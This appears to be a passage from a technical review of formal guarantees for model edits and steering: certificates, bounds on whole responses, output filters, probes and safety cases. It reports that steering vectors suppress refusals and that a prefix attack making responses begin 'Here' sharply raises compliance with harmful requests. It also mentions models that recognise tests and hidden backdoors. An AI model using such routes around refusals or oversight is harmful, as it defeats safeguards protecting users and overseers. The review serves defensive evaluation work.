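Hadad and colleagues let both the input image and the image that supplied the patches vary for the digit network. They added a third copy of the network, so that one copy supplied the patches while the other two ran the full network and the circuit on the same input image. Each pixel could change by up to 0.01 in the input image and by up to 0.012 in the image that supplied the patches. The verifier had to prove that the circuit's logit stayed within 2 of the full network's logit for every allowed combination of the two images.

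### A spike between the tests

Most people who edit a model check the result by running it on test inputs. Uddin and colleagues proved that no finite, deterministic set of such tests can certify that a skill is gone if the tester sees only the model's outputs. For any set of test inputs, they can construct a network and an ablation that pass every test even though the network still has the skill on some inputs between the tested ones.

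Suppose the tests use the inputs 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. Three extra ReLU neurons can produce a spike between 0.4 and 0.5:

100 × [max(0, x − 0.41) − 2 max(0, x − 0.45) + max(0, x − 0.49)]

This function is zero up to 0.41, rises to 4 at 0.45, and is zero again from 0.49 on. We then lower the skill's output by 2 everywhere. Before the edit, the neurons that normally produce the skill outweigh this change, and the network behaves correctly. After the edit removes those neurons, the output is just the spike minus 2. It is −2 at every test input, so the skill appears to be gone, but it is positive between 0.43 and 0.47.

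The spike can be as narrow as we like, so the surviving region can be an arbitrarily small part of the whole. The extra neurons don't feed into skill B, so even a formal proof that B is intact would not reveal the problem.

Choosing each test in light of earlier results doesn't help either. Suppose a deterministic procedure that does this approves a network from which the skill really is gone, after a finite number of tests. Adding a spike that avoids all the tested inputs produces a second network that has the skill. The procedure gets the same outputs from this network, so it runs the same tests and approves it too. Any such procedure therefore either never approves anything or sometimes approves a network that still has the skill.

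The theorem shows that such networks exist but doesn't show that they are common. To see whether training produces them, Uddin and colleagues trained 80 small networks for each input size from two to five. They found none among the networks with two or three inputs and three among the 160 with four or five. All three had passed a full grid of tests, 1,000 random tests and the checks on skill B before the solver found an input on which skill A survived. Two million random inputs then missed the surviving regions, which gives 95% confidence that each region is smaller than 1.5 millionths of the domain. If a region were exactly that size, 1,000 random tests would miss it 99.85% of the time. These networks are far smaller than any language model, so the rate is weak evidence of how often this happens in practice.

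The theorem doesn't cover random tests that the network's designer cannot predict. Such tests can show that a surviving region is probably small, as the two million inputs did, but an attacker can still search for it.

It also doesn't apply to a tester who can inspect the network. In the example, suppose someone has proved that the output never changes by more than 100 per unit of x. If a test gives an output of −2, the skill can't appear within 0.02 of that test. Tests 0.04 apart that all give −2 would therefore prove that the skill is gone along the whole line. Tests 0.1 apart leave gaps, and the spike lies in one of them.

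The same construction works for interventions, since a spike can also lie between any finite number of trial steering vectors.

### Ablation compared with steering

Uddin and colleagues also derived exactly how ablation and steering differ in a network with one hidden layer. Suppose a skill depends on a group of neurons. Ablation sets their outputs to zero. A steering vector can instead subtract an amount s from each neuron's input z, which leaves an output of max(0, z − s). The difference between the two edited networks is therefore

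sum over the group of: weight × max(0, z − s)

where the weight connects each neuron to the output. Once s is larger than the highest z that any neuron in the group can reach, every term is zero and the two edits are identical.

At lower strengths, more steering doesn't always suppress a skill further. In a counterexample from the proof, three neurons have constant inputs of 1, 2 and 3. Their weights are 4, −4 and 2, and the output has a bias of −1. The skill is active when the output is positive.

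| Steering strength s | Calculation | Output | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 × 1 − 4 × 2 + 2 × 3 − 1 | 1 | active |
| 1 | 0 − 4 × 1 + 2 × 2 − 1 | −1 | removed |
| 2 | 0 − 0 + 2 × 1 − 1 | 1 | active |
| 3 | 0 − 0 + 0 − 1 | −1 | removed |

The skill returns at a strength of 2 because the second neuron, which was holding the output down, has switched off. So a guarantee for a steering vector with a capped coefficient has to cover every value up to the cap, not just the cap itself. If all the weights from the steered neurons to the output are positive or zero, any strength above the lowest one that works will also work.

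Steering can also damage the skill the edit is meant to preserve. If the steered neurons feed into output B, then for any given input, output B changes in proportion to the steering strength until one of those neurons switches on or off. Output B doesn't change if the steered neurons have no connection to it.

The experiments used a steering vector made from the difference between average activations. In one toy network, skill B's certified radius was 0.0996 before steering. The maximum was 0.1, where the region reaches the point at which the skill should switch. The radius fell to 0.0908 at a steering strength of 4 and to 0.0656 at 16. In the threshold transformer, no strength both removed skill A and preserved skill B.

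In Uddin and colleagues' experiments, side effects seem to depend mainly on which neurons an edit reaches and on what else those neurons do. In the toy networks, steering aimed only at the neurons behind skill A left skill B's radius unchanged, just as ablation did. In the threshold transformer, ablation reduced skill B's radius by almost two-thirds. The paper's conclusion, that "surgical" edits such as ablation avoid side effects and steering doesn't, is broader than its results support. The exact formulas apply only to networks with one hidden layer. In a deeper network, the difference between the two edits passes through further nonlinear steps, and its effect is still unknown.

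### Certificates that measure and certificates that prove

Some work on larger models uses the word "certificate" for a record of measurements. *BlockCert* (Andric, 2025) studies GPT-2 small, TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters) and three layers of Llama-3.2-3B. It copies the weights of each layer into a simple format, runs the copy and the original on a few prompts, and records the largest difference between the two. It also stores cryptographic hashes so that anyone can check that they have the same files and repeat the measurement. Andric states that these certificates are evidence about the tested prompts and not guarantees for all inputs.

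BlockCert also includes a theorem, which Andric proved in the proof assistant Lean. Suppose the copy of layer i differs from the original by at most εᵢ on every input, and that each layer has a Lipschitz constant Lᵢ. Then the complete models differ by at most

the sum over all layers of: εᵢ × the product of the Lipschitz constants of all later layers

The theorem is correct, but Andric measured the values of εᵢ only on the test prompts. The Lipschitz constants are also very large, with estimates from about 160,000 to 600,000 for the five TinyLlama layers that Andric examined most closely. If all 22 layers had constants of that size, the formula would multiply an error in the first layer by more than 10¹⁰⁰. The largest difference Andric observed was about 2.

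The same approach can document an edit. Andric reduced the output of one feed-forward block in TinyLlama to a third of its size and tested the model on 12 harmless and 12 harmful requests. By a simple keyword test, refusals of harmful requests rose from none to three, and the model still answered all the harmless ones. The certificate records these counts and how far the internal activations moved. Uddin and colleagues point out that a bound on how far the outputs moved doesn't show whether a skill is gone. A large change can leave the skill intact, and a small one can damage something else.

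Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, proved claims about every possible input, but for very small, unedited models. They trained 151 one-layer transformers to name the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The models have one attention head and no feed-forward block or layer normalisation. There are 16.8 million possible inputs, few enough to check them all, and the models' average accuracy is 99.92%.

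The aim was to use an explanation of how the model works to prove a high accuracy with far less computation. The attention head gives much more weight to larger numbers and copies the number it attends to. Because attention takes a weighted average, the model must be right on a sequence if it is right on certain simpler sequences, which contain only the largest number, the last number and at most one other. Checking only these simpler sequences proved an average accuracy of at least 95.3% with about four million times less computation. Proofs that relied more heavily on the explanation needed only about a sixteenth as much computation as this one, but the best of them guaranteed an accuracy of only about 70%, and some guaranteed almost nothing.

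*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes compact proofs as a way to grade explanations of a model, since a more faithful explanation leads to a tighter bound. The proof replaces any part of the model that the explanation doesn't explain with the most harmful values that part could have on any input. Gross and colleagues call this "pessimal ablation", and it means the proof covers a whole set of patches to that part.

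Four matrices determine how much attention each number receives, and a simple approximation of their product is quite accurate. But when Gross and colleagues approximated each matrix separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst possible way, the error bound was orders of magnitude too large, so the proof guaranteed nothing useful. They suspect that larger models may often have no short explanation of why such errors don't build up.

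None of these results is a strict proof that covers both a steering set and a range of inputs for a pretrained language model. The GPT-2 attention certificates of Zhang, Huang and colleagues use a pretrained model, but most depend on sampled error terms. The table compares what the main results establish.

| Work | Claim | What varies | Largest model | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hadad and colleagues | Patching moves a logit by at most δ | Patches from images near a fixed one | Image classifier with 72 filters | Proved with a sound verifier |
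| Hadad and colleagues, three copies | A circuit matches the full network | The image and the patches | Digit classifier with about 10,000 parameters | Proved with a sound verifier |
| Uddin and colleagues, exact solver | A fixed edit removes one skill and preserves another | All token sequences, plus small changes to their vectors | Threshold transformer with 8 numbers per token | Proved in exact arithmetic |
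| Uddin and colleagues, CROWN | Same | 448 numbers entering the first layer | Two-layer softmax transformer with 64 numbers per token | Proved, but the radii may be too small |
| Sotoudeh and Thakur | A calculated weight change gives the required outputs | All inputs on a line or plane | Piecewise-linear networks | Proved for the two-copy network |
| Andric | An edit changed the outputs by a recorded amount | 24 prompts | TinyLlama, 1.1 billion parameters | Measured on those prompts |
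| Gross and colleagues | The unedited model reaches a minimum accuracy | All 16.8 million inputs | One-layer transformer with 32 numbers per token | Proved, but shorter proofs give weaker bounds |

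## How does a bound on one token become a claim about a whole response?

A verifier bounds the scores a network computes in one forward pass (a single run through its layers), and a language model produces one token per pass. But the behaviour people want to rule out usually depends on a longer text. A proof that "Sorry" stays the most likely first word does not rule out a response that begins "Sorry for the delay, here are the steps". Small effects can also build up, because each token feeds into the next pass and the steering vector is usually added again.

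### Adding up small changes

Suppose no intervention in D moves any logit by more than b. The logarithm of token i's probability is

zᵢ − log(e^z₁ + e^z₂ + …)

where the z's are the logits. The first term can rise by at most b, and the second can fall by at most b, because every exponential in the sum shrinks by a factor of e^b at most. The log-probability therefore rises by at most 2b.

The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If the limit b holds after every prefix, meaning every possible beginning of a response, then a response of T tokens becomes more likely by a factor of at most e^(2bT). The same factor applies to every response, so for any set S of responses with at most T tokens,

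probability of S with the intervention ≤ e^(2bT) × probability of S without it

The set S can represent any behaviour, but the formula is useful only if that behaviour was rare before the intervention. For common behaviours, the KL divergence gives a better limit. If every logit changes by at most b, the divergence at one token is at most b²/2, by Hoeffding's lemma. The divergences add up over T tokens, so by Pinsker's inequality the probability of any set can rise by at most b√T/2.

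| Largest logit change b | Tokens T | Largest factor | Largest rise in probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 7.4 | 1.6 percentage points |
| 0.01 | 100 | 7.4 | 5 points |
| 0.01 | 1,000 | 485 million | 16 points |
| 0.1 | 100 | 485 million | 50 points |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 7 × 10⁸⁶ | no limit |

If a harmful behaviour starts with a probability of one in a billion, b = 0.01 keeps that probability below one in 100 million over 100 tokens, but b = 0.1 lets it rise to almost one in two.

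The hard part is proving the bound b for every prefix. There are far too many prefixes to check one by one, and the intervention also changes the keys and values of earlier tokens.

Neither problem arises at the output matrix. A vector u added after the last normalisation changes token i's logit by wᵢ · u whatever the text is, and it doesn't change any keys or values. For vectors of length up to r, b is r times the length of the matrix's longest row, and the guarantee holds for every prompt. But the guarantee covers only tiny interventions. If the longest row has length 1, b = 0.01 allows vectors of length up to 0.01, while a normalised vector with 4,096 entries typically has a length of about 64.

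### When the model always picks the top token

Under greedy decoding, the model chooses the token with the highest logit, and the exponential factor disappears. We run the prompt together with the model's usual response and use a verifier to bound the margin at every position in the response. If every margin stays positive, no intervention in the set changes any token. The first token cannot change, so the model chooses the second from the same text as before, and the same argument applies to each later token.

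However, the certified radius for a whole response is the smallest radius at any position, and most responses contain near ties between the top two logits. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) ran the same models in two 16-bit number formats, which round differently. Between 49% and 100% of the greedy responses changed, depending on the model and benchmark. For one small model on maths problems, 59 of 100 responses changed. At the step they measured in each of those 59, the median gap between the top two logits was about 0.00001, and 30 were exact ties. The typical rounding error in a logit was about 0.026. An intervention that shifts the logits by a similar amount could also change such a response.

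Near ties are common enough to matter in short texts. *Vega-Fafnir* (2026), a study of rounding in a faster form of text generation, found a gap of 0.25 or less at about 4.5% of positions. At that rate, a 100-token response would have four or five such positions.

Changing a token doesn't always change the behaviour. When Du and colleagues gave a 3-billion-parameter model programming tasks, the two formats produced identical text only 26.2% of the time, yet the resulting programs either both passed or both failed the tests in 97.6% of cases. But on maths problems, switching formats changed whether the same model's final answer was correct for 19% of prompts. A proof about behaviour could therefore follow both tokens at each near tie and check every resulting text. Five near ties give up to 32 texts, but the 45 we would expect in 1,000 tokens give up to 35 trillion.

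### Searching the tree of responses

When a model samples its tokens, almost every response has a nonzero probability, so the task is to bound the total probability of the bad ones. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) does this for one model and one prompt. It starts from an oracle, which can be any deterministic program that takes a complete response and returns pass or fail.

BEAVER builds a tree whose root is the empty response. Each branch adds one token, and the probability of reaching a point in the tree is the product of the token probabilities along the way. The ends of the branches built so far form the frontier. Some are complete responses that passed, some are complete responses that failed, and the rest are unresolved. This gives two bounds on the probability that the model's response passes:

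lower bound = total probability of the responses that passed

upper bound = 1 − total probability of the responses that failed

In each round, BEAVER takes the most probable unresolved branch. If it is a complete response, the oracle checks it. Otherwise, one forward pass gives the probability of every possible next token, and each token starts a new branch. The bounds are valid after every round, so the search can stop at any time. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no method that extends one prefix per pass can resolve everything above a chosen probability in fewer passes.

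Their worked example is a toy model that answers a request to list all files with a shell command. The oracle fails any response that contains "rm", "chmod" or "/etc/passwd". The first pass gives "ls" a probability of 0.60, "echo" 0.15 and "rm" 0.12, with the rest on less likely options. The search ignores branches with a probability below 0.08. The bounds change only when the oracle checks a complete response:

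| Complete response | Probability | Verdict | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ls -la | 0.30 | pass | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| ls | 0.18 | pass | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| echo ~ | 0.10 | pass | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| rm -rf /home | 0.09 | fail | 0.58 | 0.91 |

This search takes eight forward passes and leaves a probability of 0.33 unresolved. If the oracle is allowed to fail a response as soon as "rm" or "chmod" appears, the search needs only five passes and the upper bound drops to 0.83.

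Wadhwa and colleagues tested five models on three tasks, with 300 prompts per task. Each prompt combined an ordinary request with instructions designed to provoke a bad response. They called a prompt safe if BEAVER proved that the pass probability was at least 90%, and risky if it proved that the probability was below 90%. The table gives the number of risky, safe and undecided prompts for two of the tasks, with responses of at most 32 tokens.

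| Model | Parameters | Insecure code | Toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 4 billion | 103 / 54 / 143 | 54 / 142 / 104 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 12 billion | 117 / 59 / 124 | 281 / 1 / 18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 14 billion | 120 / 19 / 161 | 262 / 0 / 38 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 30 billion | 97 / 57 / 146 | 93 / 74 / 133 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 70 billion | 155 / 25 / 120 | 279 / 1 / 20 |

BEAVER took about two minutes per prompt on average. It can handle a model with 70 billion parameters because it only runs the model and doesn't bound what happens inside it. The computation it needs depends mainly on how many different texts the model is likely to write, which grows with the length of the response. For reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, Wadhwa and colleagues sampled the working and bounded only the answer that followed.

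The method is better at proving risk than safety. It proved 14% of the cases safe across these two tasks, although the prompts were chosen to be difficult. A prompt classed as safe may still produce a bad response up to 10% of the time. For Llama-3.3-70B on the toxicity task, an average of about 21% of the probability stayed unresolved, which is far too much to prove that a behaviour is rare.

In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) search a similar tree for harmful responses only. They use a direction in the model's activations to decide which branches to explore first. A badly chosen direction slows the search but cannot make the result false, because the total probability of the harmful responses found is always a lower bound on the probability of harm. This bound can prove that a model is unsafe on a prompt, but not that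 it is safe.

### From one steering vector to a continuous set

A model with a fixed steering vector is another fixed model, so BEAVER would work on it without modification. Every forward pass would include the vector, and the resulting bounds would hold for that vector and that prompt.

With a ball of vectors, each branch of the tree has a range of probabilities instead of one number. One could draw vectors at random and run BEAVER on each. Wadhwa and colleagues do this with prompts, and conclude with 95% confidence that at least 46% of their insecure-code prompts are risky for Llama-3.3-70B. Doing the same with vectors would estimate what fraction of them are dangerous, but it could miss the worst one, which an attacker would look for.

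The factor e^(2bT) could extend a proof about the unsteered model to every intervention in the ball. Suppose BEAVER proves that the unsteered model, limited to responses of at most 32 tokens, passes with a probability of at least 95%. All other responses, including the unresolved ones, have a total probability of at most 5%. If no intervention moves a logit by more than 0.01 at any prefix, that total can grow by a factor of at most e^0.64, or about 1.9, and stays below 9.5%. The prompt is therefore safe by the 90% standard for every intervention in the set. For small vectors added at the output matrix, this would prove a claim about a continuous set of interventions and a complete short response, even on a model with 70 billion parameters. For earlier layers, we would again need a value of b that holds at every prefix.

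### Model checking and automata

Computer scientists have long used probabilistic model checking for systems that move between states at random, such as network protocols. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) apply it to text generation in *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*. Each state is the text so far, and each transition adds a token. Users write queries in a formal logic to find the probability of ever reaching a state with some property. These queries can cover the order of events as well as the final text.

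The states form the same tree that BEAVER explores, and their number grows just as quickly. To limit it, Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb kept at most 15 tokens per step, stopping sooner if the total probability of those tokens reached 80%. Five tokens from Mistral-7B still produced about 255,000 states and took more than 13 hours. At 80% per step, the retained texts may account for only a third of the probability after five tokens. The answers are exact for the restricted process but only lower bounds for the full model.

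Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb (2026), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models*, add the missing upper bound by counting all discarded probability against the claim. One of their models, which plans the manufacturing steps for a part, has a vocabulary of 53 tokens and only 7,840 possible inputs, so they could check every input outside the training and validation data. After training on half the inputs, the model put the steps in a valid order with a proved probability of at least 90% on all 2,744 test inputs. None of the plans the search kept had steps in an invalid order. This doesn't prove that the model never produces such a plan, because the search discarded 3.2% of the probability on average, and some of that could belong to invalid plans.

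Using a weighted automaton could avoid building the tree. A weighted automaton has a fixed number of states and a fixed matrix for each token. It calculates the probability of a text by multiplying the tokens' matrices in order, so summing over texts of every length becomes a single matrix calculation. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, October 2026) proposes a way to convert a one-layer transformer into such an automaton. The method first rewrites attention as a step-by-step calculation that keeps two running sums, one of the weighted values and one of the weights. It then fits an automaton to a table of the model's outputs, with a row for every possible beginning and a column for every possible ending.

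With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and beginnings and endings of at most two tokens each, that table has about 6 × 10¹⁸ entries. The first step also has a gap, because the running sums depend on the current token's query. Every new token therefore requires new sums over the whole text, whereas an automaton has to carry one state forward. Agarwal and colleagues have not run the method on a real transformer, and they describe its exponential complexity as a fundamental barrier.

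### A filter that ignores the model's internals

Another kind of guarantee already covers whole responses, all prompts and, as it turns out, all interventions. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, pair the main model with a small guide model trained only on permitted topics. The main model proposes a response y of T tokens, and a filter accepts it only if the main model's probability for y is at most 2^(kT) times the guide's probability G(y), where k sets how strict the filter is. If the filter rejects R proposals in a row, the system declines to answer. For every prompt, the probability that the system outputs y is therefore at most

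2^(kT) × R × G(y)

With k = 3 and one attempt, a 20-token response has a probability of at most 10⁻²¹ if the guide assigns its tokens an average probability of 1%. If that average is 20%, the bound exceeds 1 and so rules out nothing.

The proof makes no assumption about how the main model computes its probabilities, so it still holds if someone steers that model, provided that the filter uses the steered model's probabilities and nobody tampers with the filter or the guide. An attacker who runs the system on their own hardware can remove the filter. The bound applies to one exact response at a time. The number of forbidden responses grows exponentially with their length, so Emde and colleagues evaluate the bound on a sample of them and do not compute the total over all of them.

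### Deciding what counts as the behaviour

All these methods need a program, called an oracle, that decides whether a text shows the unwanted behaviour. In the BEAVER experiments, one oracle searches for any of 3,294 leaked email addresses, one applies a fixed set of rules for insecure code, and one is a neural network that scores toxicity.

A string match is precise but easy to evade. A response that spells out an address with "at" and "dot" still leaks the address, but the oracle passes the response. A classifier covers more wordings but makes mistakes, and an intervention could push the model towards the texts that the classifier misjudges. The certificate would then remain true even though the behaviour occurred. A second language model can act as a judge if it always gives the same verdict on the same text, but it makes similar mistakes. Nazeri and colleagues also allow human moderators,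 who could hardly read every branch of a large tree.

Nazeri and colleagues assume that a harmful text stays harmful whatever follows, so the search can stop early. The assumption holds for a leaked address but not for a false claim that the next sentence corrects. For toxicity, Wadhwa and colleagues build the assumption into the oracle, which fails any response with a prefix that scores as toxic.

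Even an exact rule can fail to capture what matters. Spieker and colleagues tested a model with 87 million parameters that writes molecules as strings of characters. They checked whether each string was complete and used chemistry software to test whether the molecule was possible. Among the prompts that led to at least one valid molecule, about two-thirds of the probability on complete strings belonged to impossible molecules. A chemist would therefore learn very little from a proof that the model's strings are complete.

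### A guarantee about a probe

Some steering methods specify the behaviour inside the network, and this makes the proof easy. Cheng, Baroni and Amo Alonso (2024), in *Linearly Controlled Language Generation with Performative Guarantees*, introduce a method called LiSeCo. At every layer they train a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the activation x and estimates the probability that the text is toxic:

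reading = 1 / (1 + e^(w · x))

Here w is a fixed list of weights, and a larger w · x means a lower reading. The aim is to keep the reading at or below a chosen limit p. If it is already low enough, LiSeCo adds nothing. Otherwise it adds the vector

θ = (log(1/p − 1) − w · x) / ‖w‖² × w

This is the shortest vector that brings the reading down to p. For example, let w = (3, 4), x = (1, −1) and p = 0.1. Then w · x = −1 and the probe reads 73%. Since log 9 is about 2.2, the formula gives θ = (3.2/25) × (3, 4), or about (0.38, 0.51). Adding θ to x raises w · x to about 2.2 and lowers the reading to 10%.

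The guarantee holds for every prompt and every token, because the formula enforces it each time. It also extends to an attacker who adds another vector of length up to r at the same layer. That vector can lower w · x by at most r‖w‖, so raising LiSeCo's target for w · x by that amount can offset it.

But the guarantee concerns the probe's reading, and a claim about the text needs a further assumption:

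whenever the readings are at most p, the probability of toxic text is also at most p

Cheng and colleagues state that they assume the probes capture the real meaning of toxicity, but there are several reasons to doubt this. The probes classified 86% to 90% of held-out comments correctly, so they made mistakes even on ordinary text. They were trained on unsteered activations, but LiSeCo applies them to steered ones, which real prompts almost never produce exactly. Later layers may also respond to signs of toxicity in directions that the probes don't measure.

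In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, the bound on one token did not always hold for the whole response. They generated up to 50 tokens per prompt and scored the text with a separate toxicity classifier. Lowering p reduced the share of toxic responses, but that share stayed below p only in Mistral-7B. The rank correlation between the probes' scores and the classifier's was 0.38 for Mistral-7B, 0.20 for Llama-3-8B and 0.06 for Pythia-6.9B. These comparisons used only 25 to 37 prompts per model, all of which had led to toxic text without steering.

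*BarrierSteer* (2026) replaces the single linear boundary with several learned ones and checks them again at every token. It makes no claim about a whole response either, because its assumptions about how activations change cover only one step at a time.

To prove the missing assumption for LiSeCo, a verifier would have to bound the rest of the network for every activation with a low enough reading. Those activations form an unbounded half-space, which is much larger than the balls that verifiers already struggle with.

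## Could guarantees of this kind support a safety claim?

LiSeCo's guarantee needs an extra assumption before it implies anything about toxic text, and every negative guarantee has a gap of this kind. Suppose a company lets customers steer its model with a dial, and wants to claim that no setting of the dial makes the model explain how to build a weapon. A proof about margins supports this claim only if four premises hold:

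- The intervention set contains every intervention that can happen in use.
- The specification rules out the harm itself.
- The proof is sound for the software that the company runs.
- The guarantee covers the prompts that matter.

If one of them is false, the proof can be correct and the model can still explain how to build the weapon.

### Where the argument can break

Even a correct proof is limited by flaws in its specification. String matches, classifiers and probes all miss some harmful texts, and writing the requirement in formal logic can introduce other errors. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, found that tools for translating plain-language requirements into logic usually produce valid formulas but often get the meaning wrong. A verifier may then prove the wrong formula, which the survey calls a risk of false assurance. Limiting individual steps may also fail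 to make the whole task safe. In one experiment described in the survey, software blocked most individually unsafe actions by agents that carry out transactions, but the agents still did not reliably complete their tasks safely.

The software premise covers rounding errors and bugs in the verifier, and also whether the verified model corresponds to the system in use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) calls for evidence of that match. A company could easily break it by compressing the weights to save memory or rewriting the hidden instructions that precede every conversation. New instructions change the activations h at later tokens, so a certificate for the old prompt no longer applies.

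Most certificates cover only one prompt, and the company cannot predict what its customers will type. It could run a verifier on every request, but verifying even the first layers of GPT-2 small can take minutes per prompt. Only an intervention at the output matrix allows a useful bound that holds for all prompts.

### Who sets the limit on size?

Whether the intervention set is realistic depends on who intervenes. The company with the dial can enforce a limit because its own software adds the vector. Suppose the dial adds αv after the last normalisation, and one unit of α changes no logit by more than 0.2. The company wants to prove that steering makes no response of up to 200 tokens more than 1,000 times as likely. By the formula e^(2bT) from the previous section, the largest logit change b may be at most

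ln(1,000) / (2 × 200) ≈ 0.017

so the company has to cap α at about 0.086. This guarantee covers every prompt and every setting that a customer might try. But it also makes the dial weak. At each step, steering can change the ratio between two tokens' probabilities by at most 3.5%, and over 200 tokens it can make a common trait at most 12 percentage points more frequent. A customer who wanted a noticeably different tone might find that disappointing. And the guarantee is only relative, because it limits what the dial adds and not what the model already does without it.

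The number format also gives an engineer a real limit on numerical error. If a system stores activations between −8 and 8 as 8-bit numbers, neighbouring values are about 0.063 apart, and rounding to the nearest one moves an entry by at most half of that. Treating the rounding errors as interventions helps with the software premise, because the intervention set then contains the difference between the exact network and the running one. For a complete proof, the set must also include the rounding in every later operation.

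Most long responses contain near ties, so the engineer cannot prove that a long response stays the same under rounding. But a certificate at a single step can show that the margin is too large for rounding to change the output. The system could then use low-precision arithmetic wherever the certificate holds and repeat the other steps at higher precision. Today's certified radii are too small for this in the early layers, where rounding to bfloat16 can move an entry further than the certificates cover.

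Someone who holds the weights can use a steering vector of any length, even one ten times as long as the activation, as Turner and colleagues did. They can also change the network that the proof describes. Adding 1,000 to one token's logit makes that token the top choice on practically every prompt, and retraining can restore whole behaviours. A certificate that short vectors fail on the original weights may still be useful for comparing two training methods, but it doesn't show what this person can make the model do. A more relevant test is to retrain the model maliciously and measure the harm, and Mishra and colleagues cite earlier work that does this for open-weight models.

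| Source of the intervention | Limit on size | Claim that can survive | What the claim leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer of a hosted model | The provider's cap | Steering at the output matrix makes no response more than a stated factor more likely | Harm that prompts cause without steering |
| Numerical error | The number format | The top token stays the same where the margin is large enough | Near ties |
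| Someone who holds the weights | None | Short vectors fail on the unmodified model | Longer vectors, weight changes and removed filters |

### Which prompts does a certified set contain?

A guarantee that covers a ball of activations at every token also applies to any other prompt of the same length whose activations fall inside those balls. A single proof could therefore in principle cover many rewordings of a request.

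In practice, the certified sets are too small for this at the first layer. In both GPT-2 and the softmax transformer of Uddin and colleagues, the nearest other token lies far outside these sets, so the only prompt they contain is the original. Prompts with similar meanings may lie closer together in later layers, but they would have to match at every position.

The inference does not work in the other direction, because a verifier may find a steering vector that produces the unwanted output even when no prompt has the same effect inside the network. Mishra and colleagues proved that a steered state almost never exactly matches the state of a real prompt.

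The argument treats the squared distance between a steered state and a prompt's state as a function of the model's weights. If the activation functions are real-analytic, as GELU and tanh are, then so is this function, meaning that it equals a power series near every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with probability zero. A single choice of weights that gives a nonzero distance rules out the first case. Because there are only countably many prompts, the probability that the distance is zero for at least one of them is also zero.

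The theorem assumes that training starts from random weights and runs for a finite number of steps. The steering vector must be random or a difference between average activations, with at least two prompts in each group. The activation function cannot be plain ReLU, and the numbers must be exact. Real models store numbers in a finite format, so an exact match can have a small positive probability. Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that the proof does not cover this case, though a model with 4-bit numbers behaved the same way in their experiments.

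### Reaching the same behaviour by another route

The theorem was tested on three chat models with 0.5 billion to about 1 billion parameters. The tests used one steering vector that suppressed refusals and another that produced an "evil" persona, with ten prompts for each. An algorithm called SipIt was then used to try to recover a prompt from the activations. SipIt tries every token in the vocabulary at the first position, keeps the one whose activation matches, and moves on to the next position.

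SipIt recovered the original prompts from unsteered activations, but from steered activations, it failed at the first token every time. When Mishra and colleagues chose the nearest token anyway, they usually got the original prompt back, and the model answered it as it normally would. This search covers only prompts as long as the original, so they also put up to 64 examples of answered harmful requests before a new request. With 32 or 64 examples, a Llama model began to comply, but its activations were further from the steered ones than with no examples.

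So a prompt can produce the same behaviour through different internal states. Mishra and colleagues also showed this with an even simpler attack, which makes the model begin its response with "Here". They measured how often models complied with 572 harmful requests, using a rough phrase-matching test.

| Model | No attack | Response starts with "Here" | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 55.9% | 99.7% | 100% |
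| Gemma-3-1B | 47.7% | 77.4% | 100% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.8% | 92.8% | 99.0% |
| Llama-3-8B with latent adversarial training | 0% | 0% | 91.0% |

Latent adversarial training exposes a model to harmful changes in its activations during training. In the last row, it stopped the one-word attack completely but had little effect on steering. A company that offers only a text interface might reasonably accept that result, but one that publishes the weights should not. Mishra and colleagues recommend reporting the two kinds of vulnerability separately.

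They do not establish how close a prompt's activations can come to a steered state, and a near match might be enough to produce the same output. A certificate could help show whether it is. If a verifier proved that the unwanted token ranks highest everywhere in a ball around the steered state, any prompt whose activations fall inside that ball would also produce the token.

Counting prompts partly answers whether they can come close to the states that steering produces. In GPT-2-XL, a single token's activation has 1,600 entries. In that many dimensions, a ball with 80% of the radius of another has about 10^−155 of its volume. There are about 10^89 prompts of nineteen tokens, so at most about 10^−66 of the larger ball's volume could lie within 80% of its radius from any of their activations. But the model accepts up to 1,024 tokens, which allows about 10^4,812 prompts. If their activations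 were spread evenly through the ball, any point in it could have one within a distance of about 0.1% of the radius. Real activations are not spread evenly, so counting cannot settle the question for long prompts.

### The dispute over guaranteed safety

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue for much broader guarantees. Their approach uses a world model, which describes mathematically how an AI system affects its surroundings, and a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects. A verifier then produces a certificate that the system meets the specification, according to the world model. The certificate can be a proof, an upper bound on the probability of harm, or an estimate that converges to such a bound.

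Their main reason is that testing can miss serious failures, especially ones that people deliberately seek out. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, and users got around its safeguards within a day. A model might also recognise that it is being tested and behave better than usual, or contain a backdoor that is practically impossible to detect without knowing the trigger. Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later helped bring the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

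In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson replies that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used formal verification to check that the Perseverance Mars lander's software had no internal bugs. That proof did not cover the landing, or even a short circuit in the computer. Dickson cites an analysis in which software accounts for about 20% of the risk in Mars missions. About half of those missions have failed, so perfect software would only have reduced the failure rate to roughly 40%.

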